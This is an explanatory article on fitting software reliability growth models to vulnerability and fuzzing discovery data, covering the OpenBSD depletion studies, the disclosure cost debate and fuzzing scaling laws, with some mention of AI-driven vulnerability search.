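# Forecasting AI-driven vulnerability discovery with software reliability growth models

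## Discovery curves and the models fitted to them

Software reliability growth models are formulas that describe how the number of bugs found in a program rises with the effort spent looking for them. Engineers have used them since the 1970s to judge when a program has been tested enough. They fit a formula to the bugs found so far, then use it to estimate how many more the next stretch of testing should find and, with some formulas, how many the program contains in total. In the 2000s, security researchers began to apply the same formulas to security flaws. Automated tools and AI models now do a growing share of the searching, and the people who run them can say fairly exactly what each search cost.

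The answers to three questions depend on such forecasts. The first is how many new flaws each additional unit of computing effort yields, and how fast that yield falls. The second is whether attackers or defenders gain once the easy flaws are gone. The third is what kind of curve would be a warning that AI systems had become dangerously good at finding flaws.

### What the curves count

A vulnerability is a software bug that an attacker could use to break security. *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007) adapts a more exact definition from Ivan Krsul, in which a vulnerability is one instance of a mistake in specifying, developing or configuring software that lets the software violate its security policy. Because each instance counts separately, a programmer who writes a faulty line and copies it once has created two vulnerabilities. A researcher who instead groups flaws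 by their cause will draw a lower discovery curve from the same finds.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and recording those that make it fail. A campaign is one search of one target with a fixed method and budget. Effort is what the search uses, measured in tester hours, machine hours, test runs, dollars, or tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). The discovery curve plots the cumulative number of distinct bugs against effort. Its slope is the yield, and one divided by the slope is the effort needed to find the next bug.

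A discovery curve can flatten because of saturation or depletion, and its shape doesn't show which. Under saturation, further effort with the same method finds almost nothing new, though another method might. Under depletion, few vulnerabilities remain in the code. Defenders want depletion, but a flat curve from one campaign is direct evidence only of saturation.

### Equal bugs and a ceiling

The Goel-Okumoto model, which dates from 1979, starts from the simplest assumption available: every bug still in the program is equally easy to find. Suppose the program begins with a bugs, and let m(t) be the number that a searcher can expect to have found after effort t. Then a − m(t) bugs remain. If each has the same small chance b of turning up in the next unit of effort, finds arrive at the rate

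dm/dt = b(a − m).

Malaiya, in *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, a set of lecture slides from Colorado State University, gives the solution. The stock of remaining bugs decays exponentially, as a radioactive sample does, so a − m(t) = a·e^(−bt), and therefore

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The curve starts with slope ab and levels off at its ceiling, a. The expected number of undiscovered vulnerabilities halves with every 0.69/b units of effort. Actual counts vary around m(t). The model treats them as a Poisson process, the standard description of independent rare events, so their standard deviation is the square root of the expected count.

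*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives the example of a system that had produced 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time. The fitted ceiling was 105 failures, with 95 percent limits of 101 and 115, so the test manager could expect about seven more. The limits are narrow because they were calculated assuming equal difficulty. They include uncertainty about a and b but not about the formula.

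### Bugs of unequal difficulty

Equal difficulty was an easy target. Yamada, Narihisa and Ohtera (1986) objected that the errors testers detect early differ from those they detect late, and pointed to a model with two types of error, easy and hard. The Musa-Okumoto logarithmic model of 1984 makes the change gradual. In the Goel-Okumoto model each find lowers the discovery rate by the same amount. In the Musa-Okumoto model each find lowers it by the same proportion. Write λ for the starting rate and θ for the proportional drop per find:

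dm/dt = λe^(−θm).

Multiplying both sides by e^(θm) and integrating gives e^(θm) − 1 = λθt, and so

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λθt).

A logarithmic curve has no upper limit, and once t is large, each doubling of effort adds about 0.69/θ bugs. Fuzzing seems to follow a similar pattern. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that discovering linearly more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines.

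Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a report for NASA, derives both formulas from one general account. Give each bug i its own probability p_i of showing itself in a single trial, where a trial might be one fuzzer input or one pass of an AI model over the code. The bug escapes one trial with probability 1 − p_i and escapes n independent trials with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The number of distinct bugs that a searcher can expect to find in n trials is therefore the sum, over all bugs, of

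1 − (1 − p_i)^n.

For small p_i, each term is very nearly 1 − e^(−p_i·n), the form Miller uses. If all the p_i are equal, the sum reduces to the Goel-Okumoto curve.

If bugs' discovery rates are unequal, the curve can flatten without stopping. For example, a program might have ten bugs that each show up once in 100 trials, ten that show up once in 10,000, ten that show up once in a million, and so on. The expected number of finds is then about 11 after 1,000 trials, 21 after 100,000 and 31 after ten million. After 1,000 trials, only the easiest band is exhausted, but the whole program can look almost exhausted because finds have slowed from one every ten trials to less than one in a thousand. The remaining bugs are much harder to find, but there are enough of them that the rate never reaches zero. Equal numbers of bugs in each band of difficulty is also roughly the pattern that produces the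 Musa-Okumoto logarithm. That pattern implies an infinite number of bugs, which no real program has, and Miller treats it as an approximation to a large but finite number.

When the harder bands hold more bugs than the easy ones, finds grow faster than a logarithm. Miller analyzes the case where the i-th easiest bug has a rate proportional to i^(−η), with η above 1, a pattern that IBM researchers had reported for design errors. Expected finds then grow as t^(1/η), so when η is 2, four times the effort yields twice as many bugs. *NOVA* (2026), an analysis of the limits of discovery through AI, gives the same law in terms of compute. After D discoveries, the compute needed for the next one grows as D^(α−1), where a larger α means that a few easy items account for more of the early finds. If compute grows exponentially, discoveries can still grow exponentially, at the growth rate of compute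 divided by α.

No mixture of easy and hard bugs can produce an expected discovery curve that bends upward, because each bug adds less to the expected total with each further trial. If a curve plotted against true effort bends upward by more than chance would explain, the cause may be an improved method, new code, or one find that led the searcher to others.

### Attention that rises and falls

Curves plotted against the calendar do bend upward, and Alhazmi and Malaiya built a model around that fact in 2005. Its rate equation is

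dy/dt = Ay(B − y),

where y is the number of vulnerabilities found by time t. The factor B − y is the dwindling stock from the Goel-Okumoto model. The additional factor y makes discovery speed up at first, and the solution,

y = B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1),

is S-shaped. Malaiya explains the three phases by the number of users. A new operating system has few, and finding its flaws earns little reward. As it spreads, more people look. When its users move on to a successor, the searchers go with them.

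If a curve flattens because people stopped looking, the vulnerabilities they would have found are still in the code, and the ceiling B depends as much on how long people kept looking as on how many flaws the product had. In the slides, a fit to Windows 98 disclosures from January 1999 to September 2002 gives a B of about 38 and easily passes a chi-squared test. A later table in the slides, taken from a 2006 thesis, lists 84 known vulnerabilities for Windows 98. The two counts may follow different inclusion rules, but a fitted ceiling that is less than half the later count is a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities a program contains.

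The turning point of an S-shaped curve is also fragile. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a model with a logistic detection rate to an IBM failure history. The fitted curve accelerates throughout the 14 days of data, but when extended to 21 days it has an inflection at about day 14.6, just after the last observation. Neither the acceleration nor the inflection establishes that discovery peaked. Huynh also tested one procedure for inferring the true shape from data. On 200 deliberately difficult simulated histories, it returned a single definite number of inflections 22 times and was wrong in 11 of those cases.

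### One set of data, two forecasts

Different models can fit the early part of a discovery curve well, so early data may not show which model is right. In a hypothetical campaign, a fuzzer finds 63 distinct bugs in 100 machine-days. A Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.01 and a Musa-Okumoto curve with λ = 1.1 and θ = 0.016 both fit the record well.

| Machine-days | Bugs found (invented) | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
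|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| 50 | 39 | 39.3 | 39.5 |
| 75 | 53 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| 100 | 63 | 63.2 | 63.5 |
| 200 | – | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| 1,000 | – | 100.0 | 182.7 |
| 10,000 | – | 100.0 | 323.5 |

Over the first 100 machine-days the two curves never differ by as much as one bug, while the scatter expected from chance in a count of 63 is about eight, so no statistical test could tell them apart. But on the Goel-Okumoto curve only 37 bugs remain, while on the Musa-Okumoto curve the fuzzer will find about 119 more by day 1,000 and will continue to find others after that. Doubling the run to 200 machine-days would barely help to decide between them, because the forecasts for the second 100 machine-days are 23 bugs for Goel-Okumoto and 31 for Musa-Okumoto, each with a scatter of about five.

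The difference affects who gains from saturation. Suppose a defender runs a fuzzer for 1,000 machine-days and fixes everything it finds, and an attacker then starts the same fuzzer. The attacker finds nothing if the Goel-Okumoto curve is right, but finds a new bug about every 17 machine-days if the Musa-Okumoto curve is right.

Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, made the same point with failures simulated at a constant rate, averaging one every two time units, so there was no improvement. Over 100 time units, a logarithmic curve, which implies steady improvement, fit the failures about as well as a straight line did. The two forecasts for the next 100 units differed by a factor of about two. Miller concluded that the data cannot show which forecast is right without further information that rules out some of the models.

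### What security data do to the assumptions

Miller's general formula assumes that trials are drawn at random from one unchanging distribution, that the program is in the same state at every trial, that fixes are perfect, and that bugs do not interact. Ordinary software testing roughly meets these conditions. Ozment, who had earlier fitted more than a dozen growth models to vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system, argued that most work on security data ignored these assumptions.

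The models assume that the search method stays constant. But the probability p_i of finding a bug depends on both the bug and the method, so a new fuzzer or AI model changes all the p_i at once, and some bugs that had a probability of zero become findable. Ozment describes a similar effect in human research, where finds spike after the community recognizes a new class of flaw, such as the integer overflow, and people search old code for it. Attackers also deliberately feed programs abnormal inputs, so a curve from tests that imitate normal use is little help in predicting what an attacker will find. A fitted ceiling on the number of bugs therefore applies to only one method, and a better method can exceed it even if no new bugs have entered the program.

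Vulnerability discoveries are often not independent either. A programmer who gets a buffer length wrong once may repeat the mistake throughout the code, and a researcher who notices it will search for other instances. Gopalakrishna and Spafford tested for this in five widely used programs, including the web server IIS and the mail server Sendmail, and found dependence for some types of vulnerability and independence for others. Ozment proposes counting detection events, so that ten related vulnerabilities found in one search make one point on the curve. This corrects the statistical problem, but the curve then leaves out nine vulnerabilities that an attacker could use.

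Some fixes fail or introduce new bugs. The Goel-Okumoto and Alhazmi-Malaiya equations both require the number of remaining bugs to fall by one with each discovery, and imperfect fixes break this assumption. Bugs can also interact. Miller's 1985 report mentions NASA experiments in which a program with two bugs could have a higher failure rate than the sum of the two bugs' individual rates.

The assumption of no new code is probably the furthest from the truth. Malaiya shows four Windows releases that together accumulated 500 vulnerabilities between July 1998 and July 2009, about 45 a year and close to a straight line, and suggests that continual additions to the code kept refilling the stock. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, puts the refilling into an equation. If U is the stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities, then

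dU/dt = η − d − χ,

where η is the rate at which new code and configuration changes introduce vulnerabilities, d is the rate of discovery, and χ is the rate at which vulnerabilities disappear unnoticed, for instance when developers rewrite or retire the code. With η at zero the stock runs down, as in the classical models. With η above zero, a searcher who suddenly becomes ten times faster sees a burst of finds while the old stock drains, and after that a steady flow. Setting dU/dt to zero gives the size of that flow, η − χ, and the searcher's speed does not appear in it. A faster search leaves fewer vulnerabilities lying undiscovered at any moment, but the long-run count of finds depends on how fast developers make new ones. So a curve that climbs steadily for years is compatible with a nearly empty stock. Faghani has tried the model only in simulation, and nobody has yet measured η for a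 real program in this framework.

Finally, the formulas need effort on the horizontal axis, but public vulnerability records give dates instead. Ozment knew of no database that recorded even a simple measure of effort, such as person-weeks spent searching. Dates also introduce patterns unrelated to the code. In Malaiya's figures, 51 of the 258 Windows NT vulnerabilities disclosed between 1995 and 2007 came out in December, compared with an average of 21.5 per calendar month. Other fields have the same problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) plots how often self-driving cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode, and the counts per 1,000 miles differ from the raw counts in both trend and level.

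Alhazmi and Malaiya measure usage as a substitute for effort, assuming that more users means more people looking for vulnerabilities. They fit a Goel-Okumoto curve with user-months on the horizontal axis, calculated by multiplying the world's internet population by a product's market share. For Windows NT 4.0, this model predicts a total of 108 vulnerabilities, while the S-shaped calendar-time model predicts 136. Ozment saw no evidence that the proxy works, since the share of users who hunt for vulnerabilities differs between products and changes with fashion and press coverage.

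### The National Academies' criticism and a partial repair

A National Research Council panel advising the US Department of Defense judged in *Reliability Growth* (2015) that software reliability growth models have "at best, limited use for making predictions" about systems in development, mainly because corrections introduce new defects, so reliability often fails to grow smoothly. The panel also objected to the models' dependence on time, since the same software has a different reliability for each pattern of use. The models also leave out the environment and hardware the software will run on.

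The panel preferred models built on measurements of the code and its developers, such as recent changes, complexity, dependencies and authorship, and it had evidence that these work. In a three-million-line system at Nortel Networks, a model based on which developers had worked together found 58 percent of the failures in 20 percent of the files. In Windows, measures of Microsoft's organizational structure predicted failures better than the other measures tested. But such models mostly help developers locate likely bugs. They do not estimate how many vulnerabilities another thousand dollars of searching will find, which is hard to do without some form of discovery curve. The panel's criticism is therefore a strong argument against long extrapolations, but a weaker one against using curves at all.

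Covariate models partly address the complaint about time by taking the effort spent on each activity as an input. For *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues (2022) created their own data because no public data set recorded effort by activity. They attacked OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web application built for training. They found 43 vulnerabilities over eight intervals of about five hours each, and logged the time they spent with two scanning tools and on manual inspection.

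In their model, a vulnerability still hidden at the start of interval i is found during that interval with probability 1 − (1 − h)^g, where h is a baseline chance of discovery and g is a multiplier that depends on the time spent on each activity. Each activity has its own weight in g, which the researchers estimate from the data. The expression has the same form as the general formula for unequal bugs, with g in place of the number of trials, so spending more time with a productive tool is equivalent to running more trials.

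Sorrentino and colleagues fitted each model to seven intervals and predicted the eighth. The clock-time version of the Alhazmi-Malaiya model missed the final count by about 2.4 vulnerabilities, while the best covariate model missed it by 0.3. They conclude that covariate models do substantially better, and the measures of fit mostly support this, even after a penalty for the models' additional parameters.

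Their results table supports a more modest reading of the forecasts. Measuring time in total hours of actual tool use instead of clock time cut the Alhazmi-Malaiya model's error from 2.4 to 1.3 with no other change. The covariate model had eight variants, with different assumptions about h. Five of them predicted the last interval less accurately than the Alhazmi-Malaiya model did with tool hours, and one of them was the worst forecaster of all. A covariate model here has at least five parameters to estimate from seven data points, and the test is a single interval with three finds. Measuring effort in tool hours seems to have been a simple and dependable improvement, while weighting the tools separately helped only with the right h, which nobody knows in advance.

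Better effort data also do not remove the tail of hard bugs. The covariate model still has a ceiling, and the weights it assigns to tools hold only for those tools. However, effort data have become easier to collect since 2007. Ozment thought the lack of effort records was unlikely ever to end, because outside researchers do not report their hours. Anyone who runs a fuzzer or an AI model over a code base can log the test runs and has the bill for any tokens used.

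## OpenBSD and the question of whether vulnerabilities run out

Between 2004 and 2007, a few researchers debated whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves fewer for attackers to find. The most careful evidence came from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers audit their own code for security flaws. Nobody had recorded how hard people searched, so the researchers had only dates to judge whether vulnerabilities were running out.

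### Rescorla's case against looking

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether reporting vulnerabilities reduces the total cost of break-ins. He presented the paper at a workshop in 2004 and published it in a journal in 2005.

Disclosing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and they break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins P. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no cost at all. But there is some probability r of rediscovery, in which an attacker finds the same flaw independently. The attacker then exploits it privately, at a cost Q, until it becomes public and the cost P follows anyway. On average, disclosure saves money only if

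r(P + Q) > P.

For example, if Q is a quarter of P, r must be above 80 percent. Rescorla expected Q to be fairly small because secrets leak from attackers to defenders (after about a month on average, by one estimate) and because owners patch slowly even after disclosure.

The value of r depends on whether a program's vulnerabilities run out. If people find bugs in random order, r can't exceed the share of the vulnerabilities that anyone will ever find. A falling discovery rate suggests a limited supply, most of which will eventually be found, so r is high, whereas a constant rate suggests a supply so large that two people will hardly ever find the same bug.

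Rescorla took his data from the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities that later became the National Vulnerability Database. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. He examined four releases separately, Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), RedHat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Neither a straight line nor a Goel-Okumoto curve showed a significant decline in any of them. When he grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by year of introduction, only the 1999 group declined clearly.

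Pooling all the vulnerabilities did produce a decline, but it was biased because a program released in 2000 could not yet have had any five-year-old bugs. Taking the pooled curve as the best case for depletion, Rescorla put the half-life of a vulnerability at about 2.5 years. (His fitted constant of 48.6 months implies 2.8 years, and elsewhere he gives 3.5.) Even in that case, disclosure brings forward a cost that might otherwise fall years later. If society discounts future costs at 3 percent a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would be at least 12 percent more costly. At a discount rate of 12 percent, the threshold rises to 52 percent. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large, and concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort going into finding and disclosing flaws. He limited this conclusion to routine reports of known kinds of flaw, and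 noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it.

The cost argument is sound given its assumptions, but the data only weakly support a constant discovery rate. The exponential fitted to RedHat 7.0 has a half-life of about 1.7 years, which is shorter than in Rescorla's best case for depletion, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate, so the data are compatible with both rapid depletion and no depletion. The argument also assumes that bugs are found in random order. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same ones first, and r will be higher for those bugs than for the average bug. Rescorla acknowledged this possibility, and Ozment (2007) later reported strong anecdotal evidence in his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, that people working independently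 find the same flaws.

### Two ways of counting the same finds

Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, compiled a cleaner data set of the vulnerabilities found in OpenBSD 2.2 over the 54 months from December 1997 to May 2002. He searched the project's archive of code changes for the dates when each flaw was introduced and fixed. He kept only flaws already present when version 2.2 came out, so that later code could not add to the pool of vulnerabilities.

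He counted these flaws in two ways. Counting each flaw separately gave 79. The grouped count gave 68, because it treated related flaws found together as one event, and did the same for secret flaws that an outside supplier fixed in one new version of its software. He fitted seven reliability growth models to each count and tested them for bias, noise, trend and goodness of fit. Three models passed on the grouped count and none on the separate count.

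The reason may be that one discovery often led to several more within days, and a smooth curve can't predict such bursts. If discoveries were independent, as the models assume, and arrived at a roughly constant rate, the median gap between them would be about 0.69 times the mean. In the grouped data, the mean gap was 23.7 days, so the median should have been about 16 days, but it was 13.5. In the separate count, the mean was 19.8 days, so the median should have been about 14 days, but it was only 7. Grouping removes most of the bursts, although Ozment warned that filtering data is always suspect, whatever the theoretical justification.

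He compared the three surviving models by having each one repeatedly predict the time to the next find from the finds before it. Musa's logarithmic model predicted best overall. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that discovery slowed gradually. The model's estimated rate fell from 0.059 to 0.031 finds a day over the 68 finds, or about 1 percent per find, and the model assumes a proportional drop of this kind. The geometric model, which makes nearly the same assumption, came second.

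At the end of the study, the logarithmic model estimated an average wait of 42.5 days for the next vulnerability to be found. That is hard to reconcile with the model's final rate of 0.031 vulnerabilities a day, which implies a wait of about 32 days. The other two models estimated 33 and 34 days. Ozment did not explain the discrepancy, so the wait is better given as roughly one to one and a half months.

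Ozment's other headline estimate was a "purification level" of 58.4 percent, where 100 percent means a program has no vulnerabilities left. He interpreted it as the share of OpenBSD 2.2's vulnerabilities that people had already found. With 68 found, that would mean the program began with about 116 countable vulnerabilities and had about 48 left. But the model's logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so the model gives no total of which 68 could be 58.4 percent. The geometric model gave 50.5 percent, which would leave about 67. These percentages are more useful as a rough index of progress than as a count of what remained.

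A separate check, the Laplace test, could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in the grouped data. The test measures whether events become rarer or more frequent over time, and a score below −1.96 indicates a decline at the 95 percent confidence level. Ozment called his results inconclusive. He also pointed out that interest in computer security had grown sharply during those years. A steady number of finds could therefore mean that each person was finding fewer.

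### Dating each bug's birth

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter extended the record to seven and a half years and fifteen releases, starting with OpenBSD 2.3 in May 1998. They traced each flaw back through earlier versions of the source code by hand and chose the earliest possible date when in doubt. A flaw's birth date was the release date of the first version that contained it, and its death date was the date of the first report or first attempted repair, whichever came earlier.

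Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87 (62 percent) were already in the code when version 2.3 came out. Ozment and Schechter called these foundational. Code from version 2.3 or before made up 61 percent of the lines in the final release, so it had vulnerabilities about in proportion to its size. Half of the foundational vulnerabilities found during the study took at least 2.6 years to find, and the median for all of them must be longer, because some had not yet been found.

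People reported 58 foundational vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. (The halves add up to 86, one short of the total in the study's main table.) The 95 percent confidence intervals were 43.1 to 72.9 for the first half and 17.6 to 38.4 for the second, so they do not overlap. Dividing the same record into eight periods made the intervals so wide that any of a straight line, an exponential or an S-shaped curve could have fitted. The data therefore support a decline but give little information about its shape. The Laplace test gave some evidence of a decline by the end of the fourth year and reached significance by the end of the sixth.

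Musa's logarithmic model was the only one of seven to pass the tests this time. It estimated that 67.6 percent of foundational vulnerabilities had already been found. The longer record also corrected Ozment's earlier estimate. In a note added to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), his first reply to Rescorla, he wrote that depletion had begun later and gone more slowly than he had predicted in that paper.

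The decline applies only to the old code. Adding up the study's table of births and deaths by release gives a less encouraging result for the whole system:

| Release period in which the flaw died | Flaws from the original code | Flaws from later code | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| 3.0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3.1 to 3.7 | 29 | 31 | 60 |

The number of vulnerabilities found in the original code fell by almost half between the first seven release periods and the last seven, but the number found in all code fell by only 18 percent, from 73 to 60, a drop that chance could easily produce. Someone who had the same reports but didn't know when each vulnerability was introduced would have seen no clear depletion. The supply of old vulnerabilities was shrinking while developers added new ones, and users of the current release were exposed to both.

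### How both results can hold

The length of the record explains part of the disagreement. Rescorla had at most about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat 7.0. The OpenBSD decline would not have been visible after three years either. His Laplace tests did show a significant decline at the very end of all four records, but he discounted it because the most recent data in such records is incomplete.

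The length of the observation period cannot explain why Rescorla's results for Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 differ from the OpenBSD result. He had at least six years of data for each, and more vulnerabilities than Ozment and Schechter had for the original OpenBSD code. OpenBSD's vulnerabilities may really have depleted faster, since its developers audited the code and it may have had fewer easy flaws. Attention to the commercial systems may also have grown faster than attention to OpenBSD. Rescorla had no separate measure of effort for any program and considered only the total number of reports, which was fairly stable from 1999 to 2003.

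Ozment and Schechter attribute much of the difference to errors in dating when flaws were introduced. ICAT often omitted older versions that a flaw also affected, which made the flaw look newer than it was. But Rescorla had already noted that this error should exaggerate depletion, because it makes flaws appear to surface soon after their introduction. Noise from bad dates makes any trend harder to detect, but this particular error does not explain why he found so little depletion.

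Search effort was unknown, so a loss of interest in the old code among researchers could also have exaggerated the OpenBSD decline. This is less of a worry than for a discontinued product, because the old code still made up most of the current release and anyone searching that release was searching it too. However, developers must have removed some old flaws by accident while rewriting code, which left fewer to find. The study didn't count these flaws even if someone reported them later, because it excluded any that were no longer in the current release.

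In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities, 114 of them from after the period that Ozment and Schechter had studied. The later period averaged about 8 vulnerabilities a year, compared with about 20 a year before. They concluded that OpenBSD had become more secure with time, although its current developers did not necessarily write safer code.

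The longer record strengthens the case for depletion, with two reservations. Shi and colleagues measured the flaws hidden in each release by counting those found later. Recent releases will look cleaner than they are because there has been less time to find their flaws. The release that introduced each vulnerability is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues traced the lines that each patch changed to earlier releases and recorded the earliest and latest. These were the same for only 38 percent of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities. In one case, 63 deleted lines traced back to release 6.2 and one to release 4.5, seventeen versions earlier.

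### What later tests did to the models

Ozment became more doubtful about the models even as the evidence for a decline grew. In his 2007 critique, he argued that a useful model must predict later finds as well as fit past data closely. By then researchers had tested most vulnerability models on fit alone, and some had combined several versions of a program in one data set. He asked researchers to analyze each release separately and to test whether discoveries were independent before fitting a model.

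In his 2007 thesis, Ozment grouped obviously related OpenBSD finds into single events and tested whether the events were independent. Some types were not, so he declined to apply any discovery model, though he still found evidence that the discovery rate was falling. The dependence considerably weakens the estimates of 58.4 and 67.6 percent, because both came from models that require independent finds. The confidence intervals around 58 and 28 are also probably somewhat too narrow, since clustered finds vary more than independent ones.

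In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) ran the kind of test that Ozment had asked for. For 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari, they fitted eight models to each month's record, beginning six months after release, and checked the fitted curves against the counts 3, 6 and 12 months later. They used up to five definitions of a vulnerability, because counts differ between sources. For example, one flaw in Firefox 13 had one entry in Mozilla's security advisories but three each in its bug tracker and the national database.

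A straight line was the best model for a release's first 12 months, and the S-shaped Alhazmi-Malaiya model was best from month 13 to month 36. After about four years, every model fell below Nguyen and Massacci's minimum standard. The logarithmic formula that had done best on OpenBSD was adequate only in the first year, and the exponential curve Rescorla used fell below the standard soon after month 15. A formula's success on one product was therefore a poor reason to trust it on another.

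A straight line can forecast next quarter's workload, but its success doesn't help estimate how many flaws remain or when discoveries will slow, because a line has no ceiling. The failure after four years probably has more to do with where researchers were looking than with the code. Nguyen and Massacci noted that researchers no longer looked for flaws in Firefox 2.0, and that new reports about it were a by-product of work on later versions.

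Even the S-shaped model's success rate depends on how one counts inconclusive fits. In an example from the study, the model fitted 39 percent of 3,895 samples well and another 38 percent inconclusively. Its success rate is therefore 39 percent if inconclusive fits count as failures and 77 percent if they count as successes. Nguyen and Massacci wrote that the inventors of models had usually counted them as successes.

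### The late first find

All the models that assume a full stock of bugs at the start and constant effort predict that discovery is fastest at the start. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that new releases often behave differently. The study covered 700 releases of 38 widely used programs, and compared the time from release to the first reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first wait was longer in 62 percent of releases, which the paper called the honeymoon effect. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

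The first wait would be longer in half of all releases if the discovery rate were constant, and in fewer than half if it were declining. The 62 percent figure is therefore evidence that discovery speeds up, but the share varied by year. It was 71 percent in 2002, 50 percent in 2001 and 49 percent in 2004. The 62 percent figure also depends on leaving out releases that shipped with a flaw already known from an earlier version. Taking those releases into account lowers the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, as expected with a constant rate.

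Clark and colleagues found that 77 percent of the first finds also affected earlier versions. Someone would probably have found these flaws sooner if they had been easy to find. The ratio was almost twice as high when the first find was a flaw that the new release had introduced. Clark and colleagues concluded that searchers need time to become familiar with new code, and that reusing old code gives them a head start. They suggested three reasons why the second find comes faster: it may resemble the first, tools built for the first search may help with the next, and news of one flaw may attract other searchers.

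Each of these explanations contradicts an assumption behind the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves. When early finds accelerate, the best fit for either curve is close to a straight line. For Goel-Okumoto, this pushes the estimated total number of flaws toward infinity, even if the program has few. An S-shaped curve can follow the slow start, but its ceiling then depends on a slowdown that has not yet happened. Measuring time from the first find avoids the initial delay, but makes the curve depend on the date of one event.

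The bias also affects short forecasts. Suppose people find the first vulnerability in a release on day 110 and the second 71 days later, in line with the median ratio. A forecast made on day 110 from the average rate so far would put the second discovery on day 220, which is 39 days too late. A few months without a discovery after a release are therefore weak evidence that it has few vulnerabilities, because people may still be learning how to search it.

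## Fuzzing campaigns and the rising cost of each new bug

Fuzzing provides a record of search effort, which the OpenBSD researchers lacked. A fuzzer can search a single version of a program using the same method throughout. Researchers can also repeat the search twenty times and average the results, which they can't do with the history of a public bug list.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

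A blackbox fuzzer, the simplest kind, generates random inputs without using feedback from the program. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records each input's coverage, the parts of the code it causes to run. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes the loop that coverage-guided fuzzers follow. The fuzzer starts with a pool of user-supplied sample inputs. It picks one, changes it at random (by flipping a bit, say) and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, hangs or misuses memory, the fuzzer reports an error. If the input causes no error but reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. The fuzzer repeats these steps until time runs out.

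In a talk for Never Work in Theory, a series on software engineering research, Marcel Böhme gave the example of a program that reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". Each character has 256 possible values, so a blackbox fuzzer needs about 4.3 billion inputs on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer can get the characters right one at a time, because each correct one reaches new code and the fuzzer saves that input to build on. Getting the first character means changing the right one of four positions to the right one of 256 values, which takes about 1,024 inputs. The fuzzer then has two saved inputs to choose from, only one of them useful, so the next character takes about 2,048. The last two take 3,072 and 4,096. The total is 10,240, about 420,000 times fewer than the blackbox fuzzer needs.

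The growing pool speeds up the search but makes it harder to model. The general formula for unequal bugs assumes that a bug has the same chance of being found in every trial, but in Böhme's example, the chance that the next input crashes the program rises from zero at the start to one in 4,096 by the end.

### The same bugs faster, or more bugs

Böhme and Falk gathered more than four CPU-years of fuzzing campaigns (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year), using two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL. Most of the programs they fuzzed came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects.

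| Programs | Fuzzer | Campaign length | Repetitions | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 | Campaigns that crashed; coverage |
| 25 from a Google test suite | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 | Known vulnerabilities; coverage |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one) | 10 | Coverage; inputs added to the pool |

The researchers simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times in their records by the number of machines, so that a crash after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so the results overstate how quickly large fleets find bugs.

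One of their two main laws is that doubling the number of machines halves the time a fuzzer takes to find bugs it can already find. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to produce crashes in 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns, and by this law 512 machines would need less than a minute. The data could not have contradicted the law, because the times for more machines come from dividing the one-machine times. A proper test needs real machines running in parallel. In a preliminary experiment of that kind, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their pools scaled little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

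The other law is that finding each additional bug in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk plotted the additional finds against the logarithm of the number of machines and got nearly straight lines. For known vulnerabilities in one-minute campaigns, a straight line explained 98.6 percent of the variation as the number of machines rose from one to 256. For coverage of the OSS-Fuzz programs, it explained more than 99 percent.

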